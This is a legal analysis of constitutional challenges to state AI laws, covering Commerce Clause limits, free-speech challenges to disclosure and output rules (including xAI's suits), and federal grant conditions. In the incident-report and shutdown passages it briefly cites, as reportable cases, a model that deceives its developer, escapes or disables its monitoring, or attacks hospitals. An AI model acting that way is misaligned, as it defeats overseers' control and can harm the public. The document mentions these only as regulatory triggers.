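In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit ruled for a challenger to a Minnesota law that barred makers of generic drugs from raising prices excessively on any drug that eventually reached a consumer in the state. Manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers and don't control where the drugs end up. Minnesota conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer over the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota.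 The court held that the law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause because it controlled the prices of sales wholly outside the state, and that the challenger did not need to show discrimination. That November, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ended the case with a final judgment based on an agreement between the parties (*Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, 2025).

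Other courts have not all agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts a 2018 appeals ruling against a similar Maryland law with a 2025 decision by an Illinois district judge, who refused to block Illinois's version. The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit. In a February 2026 brief, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to treat the law as unconstitutional control of prices outside the state.

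These cases are about prices, and no frontier AI law sets a price. Developers could cite *Ellison* to argue that a state may not directly regulate any transaction that happens entirely outside its borders, but Arnold & Porter says in its memo that it is uncertain whether this argument works outside price regulation.

An older Seventh Circuit case may be more useful to a developer that challenges the Illinois frontier law. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), Indiana had regulated how e-cigarette liquid makers in other states secured and ran their factories. The court held that Indiana could set standards for the liquid sold there but could not directly regulate factories elsewhere. *Ross* weakened the broad rule behind such decisions, but the distinction between a product sold in the state and a process carried out elsewhere could survive, because the Supreme Court left open whether other parts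 of the Constitution limit a state's reach. In a separate opinion, Kavanaugh named three clauses that might, including the one that requires states to respect one another's laws.

### The case against state frontier laws

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and that Congress should regulate model development. They combine the extraterritoriality and *Pike* tests to make this argument. Arnold & Porter's memo is more cautious and concedes some points that help states.

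#### One model for the whole country

The argument starts from how companies train models. According to an article in Lawfare, laboratories do not carry out a separate training run for each state, and each run costs millions or even billions of dollars. If one state forces a change in training, people in every other state may get the changed model.

One common reply is that technology companies can now adapt to local rules. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* traces how courts' view of the internet has changed. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down New York's limits on online adult content because publishers could not tell which users were in New York. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites and acknowledged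 how much the internet had changed. The essay concludes that companies can use tools such as geolocation to follow each state's law without redesigning a product for the whole country.

That reply works for services but not for training. A company can block a chatbot feature in one state, but training a second model for New York would be prohibitively expensive. *Paxton* was also a free-speech case and did not apply the dormant Commerce Clause.

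The states' better answer is that the three frontier laws do not tell companies how to train a model. The premise about training is true, but it matters much more for laws that states might pass later than for existing ones.

#### No way to avoid the cost

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the choices that pork farmers had. A developer cannot easily keep its model out of one state, since another company may build a product on it and offer that product there. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download and run them. Many people also use AI for free, so the developer may have no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy worry most about start-ups and open-source developers, which have fewer lawyers and less money than larger rivals.

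Arnold & Porter similarly advise that, after *Ross*, a challenger must show more than the cost of compliance. They think the best targets are laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or separating its production, laws whose costs it cannot pass on to customers, and laws that burden consumers elsewhere much more than consumers in the state. Their example is a state that regulates any AI tool "used" there, even if it arrived through consumers whom the developer could not control. But they accept that a *Pike* claim is relatively unlikely to succeed if a company can restrict access by location (geofencing).

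Frontier developers that run models on their own servers can restrict access by location. OpenAI and Anthropic already decline to offer their services in some countries. Geofencing by state would be imperfect, since users can disguise their location, but a company that made a serious effort to stay out of Illinois would have a good argument that it was not operating there. Developers that publish weights would find it much harder to keep their models out of a state, and could bring the best *Pike* challenge.

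The worry about start-ups mostly does not apply to these laws. Most start-ups do not train frontier models. Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote in September 2025, before New York adopted the $500 million revenue test and while its bill could still have blocked the release of a model. If an annual audit cost a hypothetical $5 million, that would be at most 1% of revenue for a company large enough to need one.

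Some state bills have no clear geographical limit. Perault and Ramaswamy say, for example, that California's AB 1018, a 2025 proposal on automated decisions, could reach a developer in Washington State that never did business in California. Courts can often avoid that result by reading a law narrowly. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied a presumption that the state's legislature does not mean to regulate conduct outside California.

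#### Little benefit at home

The remaining premise is that state frontier laws do little for safety. Perault and Ramaswamy describe them as costly procedure and argue that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release something dangerous. They add that writing catastrophic risk assessments may take staff away from more ordinary safety problems. If the laws' benefit is close to zero, even a modest national burden could be clearly excessive.

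Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature made the opposite one. He expects federal judges to respect the legislature's choice, and quotes Gorsuch's remark in *Ross* that such choices usually belong to the people and their representatives. Only three Justices joined that part of the opinion, so it supports him less than it seems to. His other point is better. The Supreme Court noted in *Pike* that the case did not involve safety, a field where it had long accepted local regulation.

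Courts sometimes strike down state laws that are defended as safety measures. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on most 65-foot double trailers after trial evidence showed that the trailers were about as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. A developer challenging a state AI safety law would need similarly strong evidence that frameworks and incident reports do not make people safer. That evidence would be hard to produce because the laws are new and aim to prevent rare disasters.

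In *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz's own lawyers have since acknowledged that judges almost never have the data to do this balancing well. They want legislatures to estimate a bill's costs and benefits before passing it, and federal agencies to give courts their own analyses. These proposals are sensible, but they weaken the firm's claim that the costs of existing laws substantially outweigh the benefits. A challenger has to show that the costs clearly exceed the benefits, so missing evidence favours the state.

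#### Fifty sets of rules

Opponents often add that even if each state law is tolerable, a patchwork of fifty different ones would not be. The number of laws gives this argument some force, since states enacted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2026 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). However, most state AI laws do not specifically concern frontier developers, and the three general frontier laws share most of their definitions.

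The Harvard Law Review essay argues that variety among state laws is not a constitutional injury. That is the right starting point after *Ross*, because states have long had different rules on products such as fireworks and horsemeat. The exception is when state rules contradict each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. The mudguards cost only about $30, but a truck could not cross from one state to the other without changing them. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

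State frontier AI laws do not yet impose contradictory requirements. They would if, for example, California required every model to refuse certain biology questions and Texas forbade developers to build in such refusals. A developer that hosts its model might still be able to comply by serving each state differently, but one that publishes its weights could not. A challenger would have a much stronger case against such laws than against three laws with different reporting deadlines.

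### Which duties a state can keep within its borders

The argument is easier to judge when applied to particular duties. A developer based in Texas, for example, might train its models there and sell access to them nationwide.

A framework that a state requires a developer to publish has to describe how the company works everywhere, because the company has one development process. People in every state can read it, but publishing it does not restrict what the company sells in other states. *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), from the federal appeals court that covers New York, is a close precedent. Makers of lamps that contained mercury argued that Vermont's labelling law would in practice force them to label lamps for the whole country. The court upheld the law because Vermont did not require labels elsewhere and the makers could separate the lamps they sold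 in Vermont from the rest.

The duty to follow the framework reaches further, since California could fine the company for breaking a safety commitment at its Texas laboratory. The company can argue that this regulates conduct in Texas. California could answer that the company chose the commitment and that Californians who use the model rely on it. If the state dictated the safeguards, the duty would look more like Indiana's factory rules in *Legato Vapors*.

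A duty to report incidents is the easiest to confine to one state, because the company sends the report to a state office and does not have to change how it treats customers elsewhere. If the incident happened in Texas, California needs a reason to require a report. The risk to Californians is an obvious reason if the same model is available in California. California would have a weaker claim to information about an experimental model that the company used only in Texas and never offered to anyone.

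Arnold & Porter discuss a similar problem with a hypothetical North Dakota law that regulates the development of AI applications everywhere, not just their use in North Dakota, because the state has an interest in "safe" AI. They think such a law could be vulnerable. A state is in a much stronger position if it limits its rules to models available to its residents, although it has more reason to regulate development as well when the possible harm is more severe.

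An auditor cannot examine only the Illinois part of a training run, so Illinois's annual audit must cover records and staff in Texas. This makes it more intrusive than a report. The audit requirement still doesn't dictate how the company builds its models, and the same work could satisfy several states if their requirements were compatible. Costs would grow if each state required its own auditor and method.

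States could also discriminate through their rules on auditors. If California required developers to use auditors with offices in the state, it would favour local firms. It would also repeat the fault in *Pike* by requiring work in the state that others might do more cheaply elsewhere. A licensing system open to qualified firms from any state would avoid this problem.

The effect of a shutdown requirement outside the state depends on its design. A state could require a company that hosts its model to be able to cut off users in that state, mostly by controlling access. A requirement to change the model itself would affect every copy, since the company trains one model for everyone. If developers had to keep control over weights after release, they might have to stop publishing them anywhere in the country.

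An emergency order to shut down a model completely would burden interstate commerce the most. If California ordered the Texas company to switch off servers in Virginia that serve customers in Florida, it would be directly stopping commerce between other states. The company would then have a useful argument under *Ellison*, even though no price was involved. California could point to the danger to its own residents if, for example, the model was attacking hospitals in Los Angeles. A court might well accept an order for as long as the attack continued, but the order would be easier to defend if the state had first tried to cut off access within California and block the attack itself.

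Reporting and publication duties should usually survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. Audit duties probably should too, if the state lets outside auditors compete and does not use the audit to impose its own development standards. A shutdown duty could survive if it covered only service within the state, but a power to stop a model everywhere would face a serious challenge. These are predictions, since no court appears to have decided a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to any of the three frontier laws. xAI included such a claim in its suit against Colorado.

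### The proposed obstruction doctrine

Some opponents of state regulation think the existing tests are now too weak. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) proposes another test. His earlier argument, that authority over frontier AI belongs to the federal government alone, drew heavily on the founding era. This proposal relies on more than a century of Supreme Court decisions, which he thinks share a principle that nobody has named.

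His main case is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). A man wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland, and Oregon had approved it. Washington State refused because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court struck down the refusal. Justice Louis Brandeis explained that the state was mainly preventing competition, not making roads safer, and that its action defeated the purpose of federal spending on interstate highways. From this, Frazier draws three ways in which a state law can obstruct the union:

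- it closes off access to a national market;
- it breaks up a subject that needs one national rule;
- it hinders an established federal initiative, even if no statute conflicts with the state law.

A law would fail if it did any of these things. The doctrine would not give Congress any new power, so striking down a state law could leave no rule in place, a result Frazier accepts.

He applies the first test to California's vetoed SB 1047, objecting that companies with only slight links to the state would have had to follow its rules on shutdown, audits and risk assessments to do business there. He applies the second test to New York's RAISE Act, arguing that the rules for developing frontier models must be the same everywhere.

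The doctrine would make the most difference when a law neither discriminates nor imposes a clearly excessive burden. A developer could win by persuading a judge that the subject needs uniform treatment, without proving that the law's burdens outweigh its benefits. For example, a court that upheld the RAISE Act under *Pike* because its burden was small could still strike it down under Frazier's second test.

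His best precedent for this is *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona had limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, while railways elsewhere often ran much longer ones. Crews had to break up and reassemble trains, which cost the railways in the state about $1 million a year. The Supreme Court held that train lengths, if regulated at all, had to be regulated nationally. But it reached that result after studying the evidence, which showed that shorter trains brought little or no gain in safety. The case looks more like an early version of *Pike* balancing than a rule that makes balancing unnecessary.

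Frazier anticipates the objection that *Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case and that *Ross* narrowed that doctrine. He answers that *Ross* cast doubt on weighing moral preferences against economic costs but left the principles of market access and uniformity intact. This reading is hard to reconcile with the opinions in *Ross*. The majority described the antidiscrimination rule as the core of the doctrine and urged extreme caution in going beyond it. Three Justices addressed uniformity, writing that if pig farming really needed a single national rule, the producers could ask Congress for one.

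His description of the burden is also doubtful. He says a developer cannot train models that comply at once with New York's mandates, California's expectations and whatever other states may impose. This is wrong for the present laws, because a company can generally meet all of them by following the strictest duty. His claim would be stronger if states adopted incompatible technical standards, but *Bibb* already offers a remedy for that.

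Under the test for federal initiatives, Frazier says, decades of federal investment can be enough to displace a state law without a statute, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let federal priorities alone preempt state law. A judge would also have to decide which initiatives count. The federal government has encouraged AI companies to grow, but it has also paid for work on AI safety and tested models for dangerous capabilities, so a state could argue that its frontier law supports federal policy.

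Frazier presents the paper as a starting point and admits that each of his tests rests on only a handful of cases. For now, a developer could cite those cases to support an ordinary dormant Commerce Clause claim, but a trial judge would have little reason to adopt the new doctrine in place of *Ross*.

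## Free speech limits on state disclosure and output rules

Most of the early lawsuits against state AI laws rely mainly on the First Amendment. Its text restrains only Congress, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A developer bringing a First Amendment claim does not need a conflicting federal statute, and Congress cannot permit states to violate free speech, although it can permit them to burden interstate commerce. Once the developer shows that a law restricts or compels protected speech, the state usually has to justify the law, whereas under the *Pike* test the challenger carries the burden of proof.

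The First Amendment limits federal rules in the same way as state rules. If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard for AI models, a developer could challenge it with much the same arguments it would use against SB 53.

### When a state can make a company speak

A law compels speech when it makes people say something they would not otherwise say. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a Jehovah's Witness for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. The protection against compelled speech covers facts as well as opinions. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities.

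Companies still have to publish many facts, such as the calories in a restaurant meal. Courts allow this mainly because they give commercial speech less protection than other speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three levels of review:

| Level of review | What it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate or restrict the content of noncommercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
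| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Some judges would confine the test to misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has never relied on it elsewhere, but most courts apply it more widely. In *Sorrell*, the case about mercury in lamps, the appeals court that covers New York used the test to reject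 the manufacturers' free speech claim, although nobody had been deceived.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to satisfy. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, 5 to 4, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

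The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent that most helps AI developers. California had required large social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports were noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It objected to making companies take positions on contested subjects chosen by the state but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

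### California's training data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing these rules against California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. According to PPC Land (2026), the summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

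xAI sued in the federal court for the Central District of California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case proceeds. To get one, a challenger normally has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the public interest.

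Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He reasoned that a law making a company address the public directly gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought this speech probably was commercial, because the summaries help people compare models they might use. xAI argued that California's real aim was to find bias in training data, but the evidence for that came from a supporter of the bill and not from the statute. Bernal was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the case was so far from misleading advertising. The evidence did not yet show whether California had demanded more than it needed. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces.

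The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. A similar claim against the frontier laws would be even harder to win, because those laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

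The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the brief's argument that large developers control most of the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens". That is a strong policy case for disclosure, but the aim of informing citizens creates a legal difficulty. Bernal applied a lower standard because the summaries inform customers, and a law looks less like a regulation of commercial speech the more it aims to inform citizens about public dangers.

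### Colorado's AI Act

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, the state's original AI Act. The company made six claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The free speech claims in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerned the two main kinds of duty in the law.

In one claim, xAI challenged the duty to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that it would have to alter its model Grok's training data, fine-tuning or answers to comply. It compared those choices to a social media platform's selection of posts, which the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It also argued that users have their own right to receive Grok's answers, and that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

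Colorado's best answer would have been that it was regulating decisions about jobs, loans and housing, not opinions. An employer cannot defend a discriminatory rejection on the ground that the rejection letter is speech. This argument is stronger against the employer than against the developer of a general-purpose model, who is further from the decision and may have to change the model's output for all users.

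In its other claim, xAI challenged the disclosure duties. It said it would have to describe its work in terms of Colorado's contested definition of discrimination, and that choosing how to measure bias is a matter of judgment. It also argued that companies and academics already publish research on bias and that the state could test models itself.

On 24 April the Justice Department joined the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important, so the court did not have to assess the merits of the department's arguments before allowing it to join.

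The parties also agreed to pause the case. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Colorado's attorney general not to begin enforcement or investigations over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he did so because nobody opposed the pause and it would save the parties and the court work. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional, so the agreed stay is not a finding that Colorado had violated the First Amendment.

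On 24 April, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted only the intervention and referred the requests for a pause to Chung. Some press reports confuse this sequence. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, writes that Domenico granted both that day.

On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

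Chung's order also covers replacement laws enacted in the same session, so the pause extends to SB 26-189. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request its injunction, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. If xAI continues the lawsuit, it will have to amend its complaint, because its main objection was to a duty that the new statute omits.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

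Minnesota's law directly regulates what an AI system may produce. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image of intimate parts that the photograph did not show. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, days before the law took effect on 1 August. Fortune (2026) reports that it does not dispute the state's interest in banning the distribution of fake nude images of real people without their consent. The argument is about how far the law reaches. xAI calls it an overbroad, content-based ban on speech and on tools for making images. Its best point is that the state could punish people who make or share abusive images without making the toolmaker liable for what users do.

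Minnesota can reply that victims cannot easily find or sue thousands of anonymous users, while a single company can block the images at their source. It can also cite *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images without consent. But that case concerned distribution, and the new law applies when a tool creates an image, whether or not anyone shares it.

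The courts have so far ruled only on whether the state may enforce the law during the case:

- **4 September:** Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had waited about three months to sue, had not shown irreparable harm and was asking for something against the public interest, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*.
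- **2 October:** the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement while xAI appeals. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes a one-sentence order without reasons.

The October order is a victory for xAI because it stops enforcement for now. But the court gave no reasons, so the order offers other courts no guidance on whether the law violates the First Amendment, let alone on disclosure laws.

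The Justice Department played a smaller role in Minnesota than in Colorado. It did not become a party, but on 18 August it filed a statement of interest in which it said that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and took no side on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The Colorado and Minnesota filings are the department's only known court filings against state AI laws. xAI had already sued in both cases, and neither filing has yet led to a ruling that such a law is unconstitutional.

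In October 2024 a federal judge blocked another output rule, a California law on deceptive election deepfakes, after Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued (*Kohls v. Bonta*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). His case was easier than a chatbot company's would be because he was a human speaker making political satire. It is less settled whether a model's answers count as speech at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

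A shutdown requirement would usually be easier to defend than a rule about what a model may say. A state that orders a company to shut down a model that is attacking hospitals is responding to the model's conduct, and the loss of the model's other answers is a side effect. The First Amendment objection would be overwhelming if the state ordered the shutdown because officials disliked the model's answers about immigration.

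### What the tests mean for the frontier laws

It is unclear whether anyone has sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold discussed SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that could be challenged, and mentioned no suit against either. That is only weak evidence about later months, and Illinois did not enact its law until July. A developer with a good free speech case may also prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013, from which it would learn what test a California court will apply.

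The three laws make developers produce several kinds of document, and the constitutional risk differs considerably among them.

#### A published safety framework

A framework mostly describes what a company does, such as how it tests models and protects their weights. The state can compare it to the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state might be able to make a company disclose. Business customers also have practical reasons to care whether a developer can keep control of its models, which helps the state show that the speech is commercial.

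The developer's best reply is that a framework is more than a simple disclosure. The company must write it, cover ten topics the legislature chose, and use the legislature's definition of catastrophic risk. Much of it concerns the company's general practices rather than a product on sale. xAI argued similarly in Colorado that a state cannot force a company to create a document and then call it commercial speech.

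The argument that a state could test the models itself is much weaker here than it was in Colorado. Outside testing can reveal biased answers, but it cannot show how a company guards its weights or manages a model that it uses only internally. A framework duty would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, and would survive *Zauderer* more easily if a court used that test. If a court treated the framework as noncommercial speech, as in *X Corp.*, the state would have serious difficulty defending the duty.

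#### A confidential incident report

The incident report is the easiest of the three documents to defend. A developer must tell California what happened within 15 days if, for example, a model deceives the developer and escapes monitoring. The report consists mainly of facts that the company has and the state lacks, and officials may need them quickly. PPC Land notes that Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government. States have long required companies to report workplace deaths and chemical spills.

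Requiring companies to disclose information to the state can still raise a First Amendment problem when the disclosures are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the state on request. California pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment could still apply.

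Those assessments were about the harm that other people's speech might do, whereas an incident report is about an event. The reporting duty is more open to challenge where it requires judgment, for example when a developer must decide whether a model's deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A state could reduce that problem by defining the trigger as a factual event, such as a model disabling its monitoring outside a test.

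#### An opinion about catastrophic risk

The case against compelled speech is strongest when a state requires a company to express an opinion. If California required every developer to label its model with a warning that the model might cause a catastrophe, a developer could argue that experts deeply disagree about this and that the state was making it take a side. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), when it rejected a required cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois requirement to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion.

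None of the frontier laws requires such a label. They require large developers to publish summaries of their own catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The state can argue that the existence and results of an assessment are facts, even if the assessment contains opinions. A company may conclude that the risk is negligible and explain why. SB 53 protects statements about catastrophic risk that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances, so a company does not break the law merely because its forecast proves wrong.

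Climate disclosure offers the states a useful comparison. California requires large companies to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. These reports also involve forecasts on a politically contested subject. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block that law and a related one on greenhouse gas emissions in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. But investors use climate reports to value companies, and an assessment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is less directly linked to a transaction.

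The duty to summarise risk assessments is therefore the part of current laws most exposed to a free speech challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product instead of judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. Under this advice, a state could require a developer to publish which dangerous capabilities it tested for, what the tests found and whether outsiders took part, without requiring it to say anything about the overall chance of a catastrophe.

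## Federal grants conditioned on not enforcing state AI laws

The federal government can use grant conditions to seek state action that it could not order, because states are free to turn the money down. Congress cannot command New York's legislature to repeal the RAISE Act, for example, but it can in principle offer New York a grant on condition that the state stops enforcing the act. Section 5 of Executive Order 14365 tries to use this method against state AI laws without new legislation. Section 5(a) covers broadband money that Congress has already assigned to the states, and section 5(b) covers grants that agencies award at their discretion.

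### When Washington can attach conditions to money

The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could legally buy alcohol. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The Supreme Court upheld the condition, 7 to 2, without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly.

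The Court also set limits on such conditions. A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting. It must also relate to the purpose of the money. The drinking age met this test because young people who drove across state lines to drink made the highways more dangerous. Finally, the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion. South Dakota had a real choice because it risked losing less than half of 1% of its budget.

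The Affordable Care Act, at issue in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, which came to more than 10% of an average state's budget. Seven Justices held that this threat was compulsion because it left states no real choice. The Court let states decline the expansion and keep their existing funds, but it did not say what share of a state's budget, between half of 1% and 10%, must be at risk before a condition becomes compulsion.

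Congress wrote the conditions in both cases. When an agency writes one, a court must also decide whether a statute authorised it, because the Constitution gives control of federal spending to Congress. An agency's condition can therefore be invalid even if Congress could have imposed the same one.

### The ruling on transport grants

In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told everyone who received money from his department that they had to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. The department began writing this duty into its grant agreements. Twenty states sued before signing any agreement that contained it, and Chief Judge John McConnell of the federal court in Rhode Island ruled for them on 4 November 2025, in *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation* (2025). He gave three grounds:

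1. The department had exceeded its statutory authority. Some grant statutes list factors for choosing recipients and then let the Secretary consider others, but McConnell held that such clauses do not cover conditions unrelated to the listed factors or the programme's goals.
2. The condition was arbitrary and capricious, the Administrative Procedure Act's term for a decision without adequate reasons. The department had relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider.
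3. The condition violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. It had no reasonable connection to transport, and its demand for "cooperation" was probably too vague for states to know what they were accepting.

McConnell also wrote that the department had inserted the condition to coerce the states, but unlike the Supreme Court in *NFIB*, he did not compare the money at stake with the states' budgets. His ruling is therefore more useful to a state that challenges the agency's authority or the condition's relevance to the grant than to one that argues the threatened loss is too large.

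He struck the condition from the department's grant agreements and permanently barred the department from enforcing it against the states. The department appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2026, Urban Milwaukee's *US Transportation Dept Drops ICE Cooperation Requirement* (2026) reported. The order stands, but other judges need not follow it because no appeals court has ruled on it. The department has kept using narrower powers. It cancelled $160 million in highway funding for California in a dispute over truckers' licences, using its existing authority over road safety, according to FreightWaves' *Trump Administration Waves White Flag on Transportation Funding Immigration Fight*.

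In a similar case, *County of King v. Turner* (2026), a Ninth Circuit panel has since largely upheld a preliminary injunction against new conditions on housing and transport grants to local governments. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote the 25 August opinion, and Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented in part. According to PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision* (2026), an account from the winning side, the court held that agencies may not extend their conditions on diversity programmes to parts of a local government that receive no federal money. California could make a similar objection to an AI condition, since a broadband grant does not fund the officials who enforce SB 53.

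#### Why grant terms can skip notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to "grants, benefits, or contracts" from notice-and-comment rulemaking, so an agency can usually add a grant term without notice and comment unless another statute or the agency's own rules require it. The exemption makes sense for routine terms such as reporting dates, because a state can read the terms and decline the money.

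The exemption only excuses an agency from asking for comments first. The agency still needs statutory power over the subject, and a court can still review whether it had good reasons. The Transportation Department's condition failed on both points. An agency that tied a bridge grant to a state's AI law would likewise have to identify the statute that let it do so.

### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) pays for internet connections in places with poor service or none. Congress authorised $42.45 billion for it in 2021. Under the statute, the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, each state receives at least $100 million, and most of the remaining money is divided among states by their share of the country's unserved locations.

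The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme. In June 2025 it made states hold new bidding rounds that emphasised low cost, which contributed to about $21 billion in leftover funds. States were originally allowed to spend leftover money on related needs such as telehealth, cybersecurity and digital skills, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. NTIA withdrew its approval for these "non-deployment" uses in the same overhaul.

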